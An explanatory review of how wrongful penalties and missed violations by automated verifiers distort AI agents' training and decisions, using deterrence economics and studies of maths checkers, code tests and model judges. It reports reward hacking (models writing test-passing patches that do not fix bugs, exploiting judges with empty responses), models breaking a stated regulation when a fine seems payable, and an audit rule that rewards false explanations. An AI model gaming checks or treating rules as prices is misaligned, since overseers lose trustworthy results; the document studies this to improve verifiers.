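# How noisy penalties from automated verifiers distort AI agent behaviour

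## Verifiers, their errors and how a penalty reaches an agent

An automated verifier is a program that checks the work of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Its verdict determines whether the system is rewarded or penalised. Some verifiers compare a final answer with an answer key, and some run code against tests. Others are language models that judge a response or monitor an agent and flag misconduct. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, for instance by editing files and running commands. Developers rely on verifiers because training requires far more judgements than people could supply. But verifiers make mistakes, and an agent adapts to those mistakes as well as to the task.

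If the answer key for a maths problem contains "1/2" and a model writes "0.5", a checker that compares the two texts character by character awards nothing, so the correct answer scores the same as "7". This example comes from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, and working software does fail in this way. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used maths checkers on rewritten answers that were equal to the key by construction. Two of the four rejected 25.4% and 19.1% of the rewrites between fractions and decimals. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar error, in which a checker with 1/3 in its key marks 12/36 wrong.

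### Two errors and one index

The rejected "0.5" is a wrongful penalty: the verifier penalises, or refuses to reward, acceptable conduct. Write w for the rate of this error, the share of acceptable responses that the verifier penalises. The opposite error is a missed violation, in which the verifier passes unacceptable conduct, and m is the share of unacceptable responses that get through. Youden's index combines the two rates:

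J = 1 − w − m

The verifier penalises a bad response with probability 1 − m and a good one with probability w, and J is the difference, (1 − m) − w. A perfect verifier has J = 1. When J = 0, good and bad responses are equally likely to be penalised, so a penalty gives no information about quality. When J is negative, the verifier is more likely to penalise a good response than a bad one.

J measures how well a verifier separates good responses from bad ones, but it doesn't show which error is more common. Suppose two verifiers each check 100 good responses and 100 bad ones. The first, with w = 10% and m = 30%, penalises 10 of the good and 70 of the bad. The second, with w = 30% and m = 10%, penalises 30 of the good and 90 of the bad. Both have J = 1 − w − m = 0.6, but the second is much worse for an honest agent because it penalises good responses three times as often.

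Both rates also depend on what the designer counts as acceptable. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants sound reasoning, a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is a missed violation. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a similar problem with coding agents. In 4.3% of attempts, the agent looked for an existing copy of the solution, and 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% of attempts overall. A designer who wants an agent that can debug would object to those passes, but one who cares only about the finished code would not.

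"False positive" has opposite meanings in the literatures on misconduct detection and answer checking, because "positive" refers to whatever the system is looking for. A court or a misconduct monitor looks for violations, so its false positive is a penalty on the innocent, whereas an answer checker looks for correct answers, so its false positive is a reward for a wrong one. A 2% false-positive rate from one literature therefore can't be compared with a figure from the other until both are converted to the same definition.

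| | Wrongful penalty (w) | Missed violation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Law and monitoring | false positive | false negative |
| Work on verifiable rewards | false negative | false positive |
| Common symbol in work on verifiable rewards | ρ⁻ | ρ⁺ |

### Two routes from a penalty to behaviour

A penalty can change an agent's behaviour either because the agent considers it when deciding what to do or because training on it changes the agent. Almost all the effects of a verifier's error depend on which of these happens.

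In deliberation, the agent knows of the penalty in advance. It estimates how likely the penalty is under each course of action and takes the course with the best expected result. A firm does this when deciding how carefully to fill in its tax return, and a deployed AI agent might do it if its instructions warn that a monitor will end the session at the first sign of misconduct. The penalty acts through the agent's beliefs before it chooses, so it can affect behaviour even if it is never imposed. It doesn't change the agent's goals. The economic theory of law enforcement deals with this setting.

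Penalties applied during training can change a model's behaviour even if the model has no beliefs about the verifier. A model chooses its outputs by a rule, called its policy, which consists of a very large set of numerical parameters. When the verifier penalises an output, the training procedure shifts the parameters so that similar outputs become less likely. Ray (2026) points out in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* that a policy can find verifier bugs without access to the verifier's source code, because repeated reward feedback is enough.

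An agent that can reason about a wrongful penalty may recognise the error, put it down to bad luck and carry on. During training, however, a penalty updates the policy whether or not the verdict was right, slightly changing the agent. Penalties can affect some AI systems in both ways, since a trained model may also read about penalties in its instructions and reason about them.

### How training turns a verdict into an update

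In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automated check, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common way to turn these scores into model updates. GRPO compares each response's score with the scores of other responses the same model wrote for the same prompt. One round for the problem whose answer is one half goes as follows.

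1. Sample a group. The current policy writes several responses, here four: "1/2", "0.5", "1/3" and "2".
2. Score. The verifier gives each response a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. Subtract the mean. A response that beat the group average now has a positive number, and a response that fell short has a negative one.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage of response i, A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).
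5. Update. The procedure raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in responses with a positive advantage, and lowers it in responses with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Two mechanisms limit the last step. Clipping removes any gain from moving a token's probability too far in one update, and the KL penalty lowers the objective as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of the model. The new policy then samples a new group.

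With an accurate verifier, the four rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The checker that compares texts gives 1, 0, 0 and 0 instead, which lowers the mean to 0.25 and the standard deviation to √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. A lenient model judge that passes "1/3" would give 1, 1, 1 and 0.

| Response | Advantage, accurate verifier | Advantage, text comparison | Advantage, lenient judge |
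|---|---|---|---|
| "1/2" (right) | +1.00 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| "0.5" (right) | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| "1/3" (wrong) | −1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| "2" (wrong) | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

Under text comparison, training discourages "0.5" just as strongly as it does the wrong answers, and reinforces "1/2" more than it would with an accurate verifier. The lenient judge's error makes training reinforce "1/3" as strongly as the two right answers. In each case, one mistaken verdict changes all four advantages, because they are all calculated from the same group mean and standard deviation.

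In this scheme, a reward of zero becomes a negative advantage as soon as another response in the group scores 1. This is why w includes withholding a reward from good work as well as penalising it outright. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) note in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the normalisation cancels any linear change to the reward, so a designer who replaces the 0 for a failed check with −10 gets exactly the same advantages. The sizes of the rewards start to matter once there is a third possible outcome, such as a zero for declining to answer.

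When all four responses get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. A checker that rejected every correct answer to a problem would therefore prevent the model from learning from that problem, but would not train it to avoid correct answers. Gupta and Joshi observe that such groups are common even with a correct verifier.

The opposite case is a group in which one response's reward differs from all the others. That response's advantage has size √(G − 1), where G is the size of the group. This is 1.73 in a group of four and 7.9 in a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when nearly all answers are right, or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation is small and the advantages are correspondingly large. If a policy gets a problem right 64 times out of 64 but the verifier rejects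 one answer because it is written "0.5", training pushes hardest against that correct answer. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, would give the same response an advantage of only −0.98.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two verifiers with the same w and m can still affect an agent very differently, because their errors can have different triggers. *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse*, a study of training under faulty verifiers, distinguishes random from systematic errors, and Gupta and Joshi base their synthesis on this distinction.

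A verifier's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the conduct was acceptable, and not on anything else about the task or the response. Researchers produce such errors by using a random number generator to flip a fixed share of verdicts. Real verifiers produce them less often than mathematical analyses assume. Occasional test timeouts on an overloaded machine are nearly random, but they affect long-running programs more than short ones.

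A systematic error recurs whenever the task or response has a particular feature. The rejection of "0.5" is one example. Another comes from a checker in Xin's audit that accepts any number within 0.01% of the key. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000, but accepted all of them when the key was 10,000 or more. Across the test set it accepted 16.0% of off-by-one answers, but this average doesn't describe its behaviour on any single problem.

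An exploitable error is a systematic missed violation that the agent can learn to cause. The off-by-one error hardly qualifies, because the agent does not choose the size of the answer in the key, and finding a number that is wrong by one in 10,000 is usually about as much work as finding the right one. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi report that some language models used as judges pass a response consisting of a single colon, which any model can write. Across a set of such empty responses, including single symbols and stock openers, the average rate of missed violations was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, both now old models.

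An agent can learn to avoid or provoke a verifier's systematic errors, and errors it can exploit this way can make learning fail. It cannot influence random errors, which mostly just slow learning down.

In practice, verifier errors also cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement on groups of eight responses in which a checker's failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 (0 would mean that errors within a group are independent, 1 that they always occur together). Some of that correlation may arise only because all eight responses are attempts at the same hard problem. But most mathematical analyses of GRPO assume independent errors, and the clustering is a reason to treat their predictions as approximations.

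### How often real verifiers err

The best-documented error rates come from mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report Cai and colleagues' figures for two verifiers, a rule-based checker and a language model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. El Mansouri and colleagues measured three reward models, which are trained to score responses, after converting their scores to pass or fail. Two of these models judged answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the third judged programs from APPS, a coding set.

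| Verifier | Test set | w | m | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 32.4% | 21.6% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (code) | 23.3% | 53.0% | 0.24 |

AceMath-7B-RM has a higher J than the language model on MATH-500, yet it rejects two in five correct answers. The comparison is rough because El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers artificially, by changing numbers in correct answers or adding bugs to working code, and a model's own mistakes may well be harder to spot. They also had only 747 correct and 747 wrong answers for the GSM8K rows. By their own bound, this leaves J uncertain by about 0.11 either way, which is enough for the ranges of the two GSM8K models to overlap.

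Other studies also find that rule-based checkers impose some wrongful penalties and miss almost no violations. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, for example, finds that open-source rule-based checkers often fail to recognise equivalent answers in another format. Gupta and Joshi put the average recall of such checkers, the share of correct answers they accept, at 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics, so w is between 7% and 14%. On general science questions, recall drops to between 0.35 and 0.58, and w rises to between 42% and 65%.

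Much of this depends on how the checker is configured. In Xin's audit of 307,420 verdicts, the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the answer key. Two configurations of one software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. With that library's default configuration, 93.0% of the failures involved whitespace or punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. These results show that a value of w is specific to the software and its settings, but they are not values of w for any actual agent, since no model produces these rewrites in the proportions that Xin generated.

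A wrong answer key is worse than an overly strict checker because it causes both errors, rejecting the right answer and accepting the wrong one. Gupta and Joshi cite an 11% rate of faulty reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises.

Studies of code verifiers usually measure something other than w or m. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must repair a bug in real software and a test suite determines whether the repair (the patch) is accepted. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, tried to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, and it succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks. One patch for the web framework Django changed the program's behaviour only for the file names that appeared in the test. The 22.4% is the share of tasks whose tests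 accepted at least one wrong patch, whereas m would be the share of wrong patches that the tests accept.

Rajan's first version put the figure at 28.6%, and Gupta and Joshi quote 28.5%. Rajan then ran every successful patch against the reference fix and found that, on three of the 14 tasks classed as faulty, the audit had itself wrongly penalised a correct patch.

Test suites on the same benchmark also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models failed most often, which found this defect in at least 59.4% of them. The sample leans heavily towards bad tasks, since models sometimes fail because a test rejects correct work. But even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would have this defect. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes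 a later review of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which found roughly 30% of tasks too strict, too vague or misleading.

Asking a model to write better tests does not obviously help. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the wrong patches, the reference fix failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%). The causes were mundane errors, such as a wrong import path, a repeated argument, or an assertion that reversed the function's documented behaviour. Adding those tests without first running them on a known good solution would have replaced missed violations with wrongful penalties.

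### Which way a verifier errs

Gupta and Joshi argue that whether a verifier rejects too much or accepts too much depends on what it checks and who built it. They consider the verifier's type a poor guide, which counts against the generalisation that rules reject too much and models accept too much.

A checker that compares a response with a single reference accepts only a short list of forms. It rejects correct answers in forms that the programmer did not foresee, so its errors are mostly wrongful penalties. A test suite tries a finite number of inputs and passes any program that behaves well on them, whatever the program does on other inputs, so it tends to miss violations. A model judge, which neither checks against a list nor runs the program, can approve a response because of a superficial cue.

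A fixed rule lets bad work through if it checks only a stand-in for the real goal. On one logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi discuss, the checker tested only the predicted labels, and models learned to list labels instead of working out the rule behind them. A test suite rejects good work if it requires details that the task left open. The Qwen Team found tests drawn from real software projects that required a typographical error as output.

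A programmer who writes tests alongside a repair is confirming that the repair works, and has little reason to imagine the many ways a different patch could be wrong. A model instructed to block one particular bad patch may inadvertently write a test so strict that it also rejects the good patch. This is an interpretation, but it fits Rajan's findings on both kinds of test.

A stricter check usually passes fewer wrong answers but rejects more correct ones. Ray compared an open-source maths checker with a stricter one on 100 answers. The open-source checker passed 10 of the 60 wrong answers, where the expected value appeared somewhere in the text but not as the final answer. The stricter checker passed none of them. Neither rejected any of the 40 correct answers, but the stricter checker could interpret only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for the looser one. Ray warns that strictness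 may lead to wrongful penalties in real use, where valid answers come in many more formats.

### Why the rates drift

Developers normally measure w and m before training, as averages over a fixed collection of responses. Training then changes the agent's responses, so the measured values may no longer apply.

Suppose a judge misses 1% of ordinary wrong answers but 90% of wrong answers that begin with a certain stock phrase. If 1% of the wrong answers begin that way, m is 1.9%. If training brings the share up to 50%, m is 45.5%, and nobody has touched the judge. Rajan's audit contains a real instance of how much the rate owes to the agent. With the tests unchanged and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the attack, the share of tasks that accepted a wrong patch went from 22.4% to 57.8%. (Both attackers saw part of the reference fix. Without it the stronger one managed 32.0%.)

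Gupta and Joshi cite a similar pattern for a verifier that works without an answer key. As the models producing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17%, so m rose from 32% to 83%. Stronger models presumably make mistakes that look more like correct work. The same verifier also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest.

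It is less certain how far this applies to training, because the comparison was between different models rather than stages of one training run. Gupta and Joshi treat drift in verifiers that do have an answer key as a hypothesis, and they cite a counterexample in which leaky tests for simple programming exercises passed no more wrong code after 800 training steps than before. The Qwen Team make the stronger claim that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy grows more capable. *DeepSeekMath* addressed a milder version of this concern by retraining its reward model on the policy's latest outputs during training.

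The share of penalties that are wrongful rises as the agent gets more answers right, even if w and m stay constant. The rule-based checker from MATH-500 has w = 10.4% and m = 0. If it grades 1,000 responses and 20% are right, it rejects all 800 wrong answers and about 21 right ones, so 2.5% of its penalties are wrongful. At 80% right, the wrongful share is 29%. At 95% right, the checker rejects 50 wrong answers and about 99 right ones, so about two-thirds of its penalties are wrongful.

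## How errors in both directions weaken the incentive to comply

An agent that weighs penalties in advance has less reason to be honest if the verifier sometimes penalises honest work too. The size of this reduction follows from the model of crime in the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as ordinary decision-makers who break a rule whenever they expect to benefit. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) traces the approach to eighteenth-century writers, above all the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, and credits Becker with first formalising it in economic terms.

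Suppose a factory would save $1 million by dumping its waste instead of carting it to a disposal site. Inspectors catch one dumper in four, and the fine is $3 million. The expected fine is $750,000, so the factory dumps. It would stop if the fine rose above $4 million, or if inspectors caught more than one dumper in three. For an AI agent, the gain might be the time it saves by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug, and the penalty might be a lost reward or the end of its session. This reasoning requires only that the agent can compare the gain and the penalty on one scale.

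In this simple version, the only enforcement error is that some offenders escape punishment. Harris added wrongful convictions to the model in 1970, and Png set out the effects of both errors in 1986, as Rizzolli and Stanca recount in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (2012).

### The compliance condition

Take a verifier that checks everything an agent does and imposes a penalty s whenever it flags a violation. An agent that complies still expects to lose ws, because the verifier flags a share w of acceptable conduct. An agent that breaks the rule gains b and expects to lose (1 − m)s. Complying is at least as good as violating when

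−ws ≥ b − (1 − m)s

which rearranges to

b ≤ (1 − w − m)s = Js

A penalty of s from an imperfect verifier deters as much as a penalty of Js from a perfect one. Polinsky and Shavell derive the same condition with one more factor, the probability p that the authority examines the case, which lowers the effective penalty to pJs.

Suppose the penalty s is 10, the chance w of wrongly penalising a complier is 0.1, and the chance m of missing a violation is 0.2, so that J = 1 − w − m = 0.7. A complier expects to lose 1 and a violator expects to lose 8. The difference is 7, so an agent that would gain 6 from a violation complies and an agent that would gain 8 does not. A perfect verifier with the same penalty would deter violations that gain the agent up to 10. The designer must raise the penalty to 10 / 0.7, or about 14.3, to get the same deterrence from the imperfect verifier. A complier then expects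 to lose 1.43 and a violator 11.43, which brings the difference back to 10. The higher penalty also raises the expected loss of agents that comply by 43%.

The required penalty grows quickly as verifiers get worse. To deter misconduct that gains an agent 10, the penalty must be about 11 with the rule-based maths checker that Cai and colleagues measured (J = 0.90), 20 with their language-model verifier (J = 0.50), and about 42 with RM-Mistral-7B, the code judge that El Mansouri and colleagues measured (J = 0.24). These verifiers were used for grading answers, not for detecting misconduct, so the figures give only a sense of scale.

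At J = 0, no penalty deters violations, however large, because the agent expects to lose the same amount whether or not it complies. When J is negative, a larger penalty makes violations more attractive. Polinsky and Shavell exclude this case by assuming that a guilty person is more likely than an innocent one to be found liable. This is reasonable for courts, but it can fail for automated checks.

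### Why a wrongful penalty does as much harm as a missed violation

Since w and m enter J in the same way, an extra percentage point of either weakens deterrence by the same amount. Polinsky and Shavell credit Png with first emphasising that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence. This surprises many people, because a verifier that wrongly flags honest work looks harsh, and one might expect harshness to make agents behave better.

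| Error rates (s = 10) | Complier expects to lose | Violator expects to lose | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.1, m = 0.2 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| w = 0.2, m = 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| w = 0.1, m = 0.3 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

Suppose the penalty is 10. If the verifier misses violations 10 percentage points more often, the expected penalty for violating falls by 1. Wrongly penalizing compliance 10 percentage points more often raises the expected penalty for complying by 1 and leaves the expected penalty for violating unchanged. The agent responds only to the difference between the two expected penalties, so both errors weaken its incentive to comply by the same amount.

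A stricter verifier therefore doesn't always deter violations better. If tightening a check lowers the rate of missed violations, m, by five percentage points but raises the rate of wrongful penalties, w, by the same amount, deterrence is unchanged and honest work is penalised more often. Tightening strengthens deterrence only if m falls by more than w rises.

This equivalence holds between error rates, but papers sometimes describe it as if it held between individual cases. Rizzolli and Stanca, for instance, describe convicting one more innocent person as just as harmful as acquitting one more guilty person. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 agents comply and 50 do not. One more wrongful penalty raises w by about 0.1 percentage points, whereas one more missed violation raises m by 2 points. The missed violation therefore weakens the incentive 19 times as much, because there are 19 times as many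 compliant agents as violators. A developer who compares the number of complaints about false alarms with the number of known missed violations can therefore misjudge which error weakens the incentive more.

When the limit falls from 7 to 6, only agents whose gain lies between 6 and 7 switch from complying to violating. If few agents have gains in that range, the errors have little effect on compliance.

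The model also assumes that agents know w and m. Rizzolli and Stanca cite an argument by Ehrlich that wrongful convictions can strengthen deterrence if onlookers believe the convicted are guilty. The onlookers see more people punished, conclude that fewer offenders escape, and behave better. An AI agent could make the same mistake if it sees how often a monitor flags other agents but not whether the flags were right.

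### When the agent dislikes risk

The condition b ≤ Js applies to a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about averages. Such an agent considers a 10% chance of losing €100 as bad as losing €10 for certain. Most people would rather lose the €10. Economists describe this preference with a utility function U, which measures how much a person values a given amount of money. U flattens out as wealth grows, so each additional euro is worth less than the last.

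Rizzolli and Stanca show that the equivalence fails for a person like this. Write Y for starting wealth. For each unit of probability, the two errors reduce the advantage of complying by

- U(Y) − U(Y − s) for wrongful penalties
- U(Y + b) − U(Y + b − s) for missed violations

Both expressions give the value of avoiding the penalty s. But a penalised complier has not gained b, so they are poorer than a penalised violator, and each euro is worth more to them. The loss from a wrongful penalty is therefore larger than the relief from a missed violation, and a one-point increase in w weakens the incentive to comply more than a one-point increase in m.

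The difference can be large. If U is the square root of wealth and Y, b and s all equal 10, avoiding the penalty is worth √10 − √0 = 3.16 to the complier and √20 − √10 = 1.31 to the violator. A one-point rise in the rate of wrongful penalties then reduces deterrence 2.4 times as much as a one-point rise in the rate of missed violations.

Rizzolli and Stanca give two further reasons why wrongful penalties might be worse. People tend to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size (loss aversion), and a wrongful penalty leaves a complier below the starting point. People may also object to wrongful punishment in itself. Punishing someone for following a rule undermines the rule as a guide to conduct, whereas letting an offender escape leaves it intact. *In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) extends the theory to distorted perceptions of probability and to emotions such as guilt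 and shame, and finds that several of these factors also make wrongful convictions the more harmful error.

### The theft experiment

Court records can't easily settle the question, because a rise in convictions may mean more crime, more wrongful convictions or fewer wrongful acquittals. Rizzolli and Stanca therefore set the error rates themselves, in a laboratory game with 192 undergraduates in Milan. Each participant started with a known sum, usually €10, and decided whether to steal €10 from an anonymous partner. Those who stole kept the money but had a stated probability of paying a €10 fine, and those who did not steal had a different stated probability of paying the same fine.

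In the first study, 48 participants made the choice under every condition.

| Wrongful penalties (w) | Missed violations (m) | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 81.3% |
| 50% | 0 | 86.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 77.1% |

With no errors, Js and b were both €10, so a risk-neutral participant had no monetary reason to prefer either choice. In the other three conditions, J was 0.5 and stealing paid €5 more on average. Either error on its own raised theft by more than 50 percentage points, which strongly supports the claim that wrongful penalties weaken deterrence. Wrongful penalties raised theft slightly more than missed violations did, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Risk aversion predicts that the theft rate in the mixed condition would fall between the rates for the two pure errors. The observed rate was below both, though with only 48 participants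 that may be chance.

The second study's results were clearer. Another 144 participants each made a single choice in one of four conditions. Rizzolli and Stanca varied the starting sum as well as the error, to separate risk aversion from a special dislike of losses or of wrongful punishment. A participant who starts with €20 and faces wrongful penalties ends up with €20 for certain after stealing, and with €20 or €10 after staying honest. A participant who starts with €10 and faces missed violations ends up with €10 for certain after staying honest, and with €20 or €10 after stealing. For any utility function U, stealing raises expected utility by the same amount in both cases, half of U(20) − U(10).

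| Starting sum | Error (rate 50%) | Advantage of stealing | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | Missed violations | half of U(20) − U(10) | 75.0% |
| €20 | Wrongful penalties | half of U(20) − U(10) | 77.8% |
| €10 | Wrongful penalties | half of U(10) − U(0) | 91.7% |
| €0 | Missed violations | half of U(10) − U(0) | 94.4% |

Among participants who started with €10, wrongful penalties led to 17 points more theft than missed violations (significant at the 5% level). Once the advantage of stealing was equal, the type of error made no detectable difference. Ordinary risk aversion therefore explains the whole asymmetry, and the results do not support the ideas about loss aversion and wrongful punishment. The experiment could not test for public shame because nobody learned of anyone else's fine.

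Error rates of 25% and 50% are also too coarse to show exactly how many points of m have the same effect as one point of w. An AI agent has no wealth for a penalty to reduce, so wrongful penalties do more harm than missed violations only if the agent acts as though it were risk-averse, which should be measured rather than assumed.

### Punishing the wrong agent

A different objection is that some wrongful convictions do not weaken deterrence. Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, distinguishes mistakes about the act from mistakes about identity. A speed camera that misreads a lawful driver's speed makes a mistake about the act, because no offence happened. Convicting one person of another's robbery is a mistake about identity.

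Lando's earlier paper *When is the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard Optimal?* (2002) explains the point with a potential murderer. If this person decides not to kill, there is no victim and no investigation, and so no chance of a wrongful conviction for that murder. A court might still convict them of a murder that someone else committed, but committing one themselves would not remove that risk. The expected loss ws now falls on violators as well as compliers:

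−ws ≥ b − (1 − m)s − ws

The wrongful penalty cancels, leaving b ≤ (1 − m)s. With the earlier numbers, the penalty deters gains up to 8 instead of 7, and raising w does not change this limit.

Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) reply in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* that the cancellation happens only in very limited circumstances and that wrongful convictions do lower deterrence in general. Lando's own 2002 paper notes that the cancellation requires two punishments to be twice as bad as one, and mentions the death penalty and social stigma as possible exceptions.

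A monitor that ends an agent's session is another such case, because it can do so only once. A violator keeps its session only if the monitor misses the violation and also does not blame the agent for someone else's. If the two errors are independent, this happens with probability m(1 − w). With w = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the violator loses the session with probability 0.82 and the complier with probability 0.1. The penalty deters gains up to 7.2, so nearly all the harm from wrongful penalties returns. Blaming the wrong agent may also raise m, because the investigator then usually stops looking for the violator.

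Lando accepts that convicting the wrong person can strengthen or weaken deterrence, but expects the effect to be small. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, says economists have reached no consensus and argues that both sides overlook stigma. If wrongful convictions are common, a criminal record is weaker evidence about the person who has it.

The original result applies to most automated verifiers. Lando accepts it for speeding, careless driving and breach of contract, where there may be an investigation even though nobody has broken a rule. It also applies to an answer checker or test suite, because these examine every submission, good or bad. Mistakes about identity become possible when several agents edit the same files and a monitor has to work out which one caused the damage.

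### Language models facing a stated fine

This matters for AI only if agents weigh penalties. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested whether they do, using twelve language models, ten of them with open weights. Each model played a company's purchasing assistant and had to recommend one of five suppliers of printer toner. Three suppliers had no environmental certificate, charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered in two or three days. The other two were certified, but charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took about a week to deliver. The model's instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000, and complying with it meant choosing a certified supplier.

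The researchers worded the regulation in three ways. The imperative version said the regulation "requires" certified suppliers. The informational version said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. The discretionary version added that the company could still use any supplier. They combined each version with four levels of enforcement and ran every combination 25 times per model.

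The four levels were no fine, a $2,400 fine with an audit "unlikely but possible", a $4,800 fine with an audit "possible", and a $7,200 fine with an audit "likely". The models were given no numerical odds. For their own analysis, Okamoto and colleagues assigned probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, making the expected fines $480, $2,400 and $5,760. The cheapest uncertified supplier saved $2,400, so Becker's agent would break the rule at the first two levels, be roughly indifferent at the third and comply at the fourth.

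Averaging the twelve models' results gives these compliance rates:

| Wording | No fine | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Informational | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Discretionary | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

Only the discretionary row fits Becker's model, which predicts that compliance rises at every step. Under the other two wordings, most models complied when there was no fine, and adding a small one made them comply less. Becker's model can't produce this drop, because a fine that falls only on violators never makes violating more attractive.

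Okamoto and colleagues explain the drop with Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000). When day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now regarded lateness as something they could pay for. On this reading, a stated fine turns a prohibition into a penalty to be weighed against the gain from breaking the rule, and the model then accepts the penalty for the sake of the gain.

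The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Under the imperative wording, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time at every level of enforcement. Gemini 3 Flash complied in 100% of trials with no fine, 34% with the small fine, 86% with the medium one and 100% with the large one. Once there was a fine, Gemini behaved much like Becker's agent, while the other two behaved as if the rule were binding.

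Another possible explanation for the drop is that the models expected lax enforcement, because the sentence that introduced the small fine also described an audit as unlikely. The experiment raised the fine and the odds of an audit together, so its results cannot separate the two effects. A further test gives the price explanation some support. With the medium fine and informational wording, calling the payment a "charge" instead of a "fine" cut Gemini's compliance from 64% to 28%. But compliance was 60% with "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial, and with 25 trials a figure near 50% is uncertain by almost 20 points either way.

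Changing the wording had a larger effect than changing the penalty, at least where penalties were weak. Switching from imperative to discretionary wording lowered compliance by 83 points with no fine, but by only about 25 with a large one. With no fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in every trial where the regulation used "expects" for certified suppliers, but in only 8% of trials where it used "recommends". With a large fine, it complied in every trial under both verbs.

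Some of this behaviour is a correct reading of the instructions. A model told it may use any supplier breaks no rule by choosing the cheapest, so the discretionary row partly measures how models respond to a permission. For models that treat a clear rule as binding, though, stating a weak penalty may be worse than stating none.

Two other results fit the idea that models weigh the consequences. Under the informational wording with a small fine, a message that another office had just paid a $4,800 fine raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. The stated odds of an audit had not changed, but a sensible agent would revise its estimate of them. Under the same conditions, a message that the certified suppliers would deliver too late cut every model's compliance to 9% or less. In terms of the compliance condition, the deadline raised b. The models mentioned the regulation or its enforcement in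 96% of the 6,743 violations the researchers classified, so the violations were not oversights.

In this experiment, only uncertified purchases were fined, so w was zero throughout. The results therefore concern only the violator's side of the condition, (1 − m)s, and do not show how a model responds when honest conduct is also penalised.

### When honest reports attract the penalty

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. In a maths problem, the parts are the numbers. A verifier checks a rating by changing that part of the input three times and counting how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared difference between the rating and the share of the three trials in which the answer changed.

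Three trials give only a rough measurement of influence, so a model usually loses points even for an honest rating, which works like a wrongful penalty. If changing a number alters the answer half the time, the honest rating is 0.5, but the share measured over three trials can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For a true influence Δ and n trials, the average penalty on an honest rating is Δ(1 − Δ)/n, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083.

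The verifier can't check everything, and the damage depends on how it selects what to check. Under proportional auditing, it checks a part more often the more important the model rated it, so it never checks a part rated 0. An honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average whenever the verifier checks it, while a false rating of 0 loses nothing. In the simpler model, m is 1 for this kind of lie, so J = −w. Because this index is negative, a heavier penalty would only strengthen the incentive to lie.

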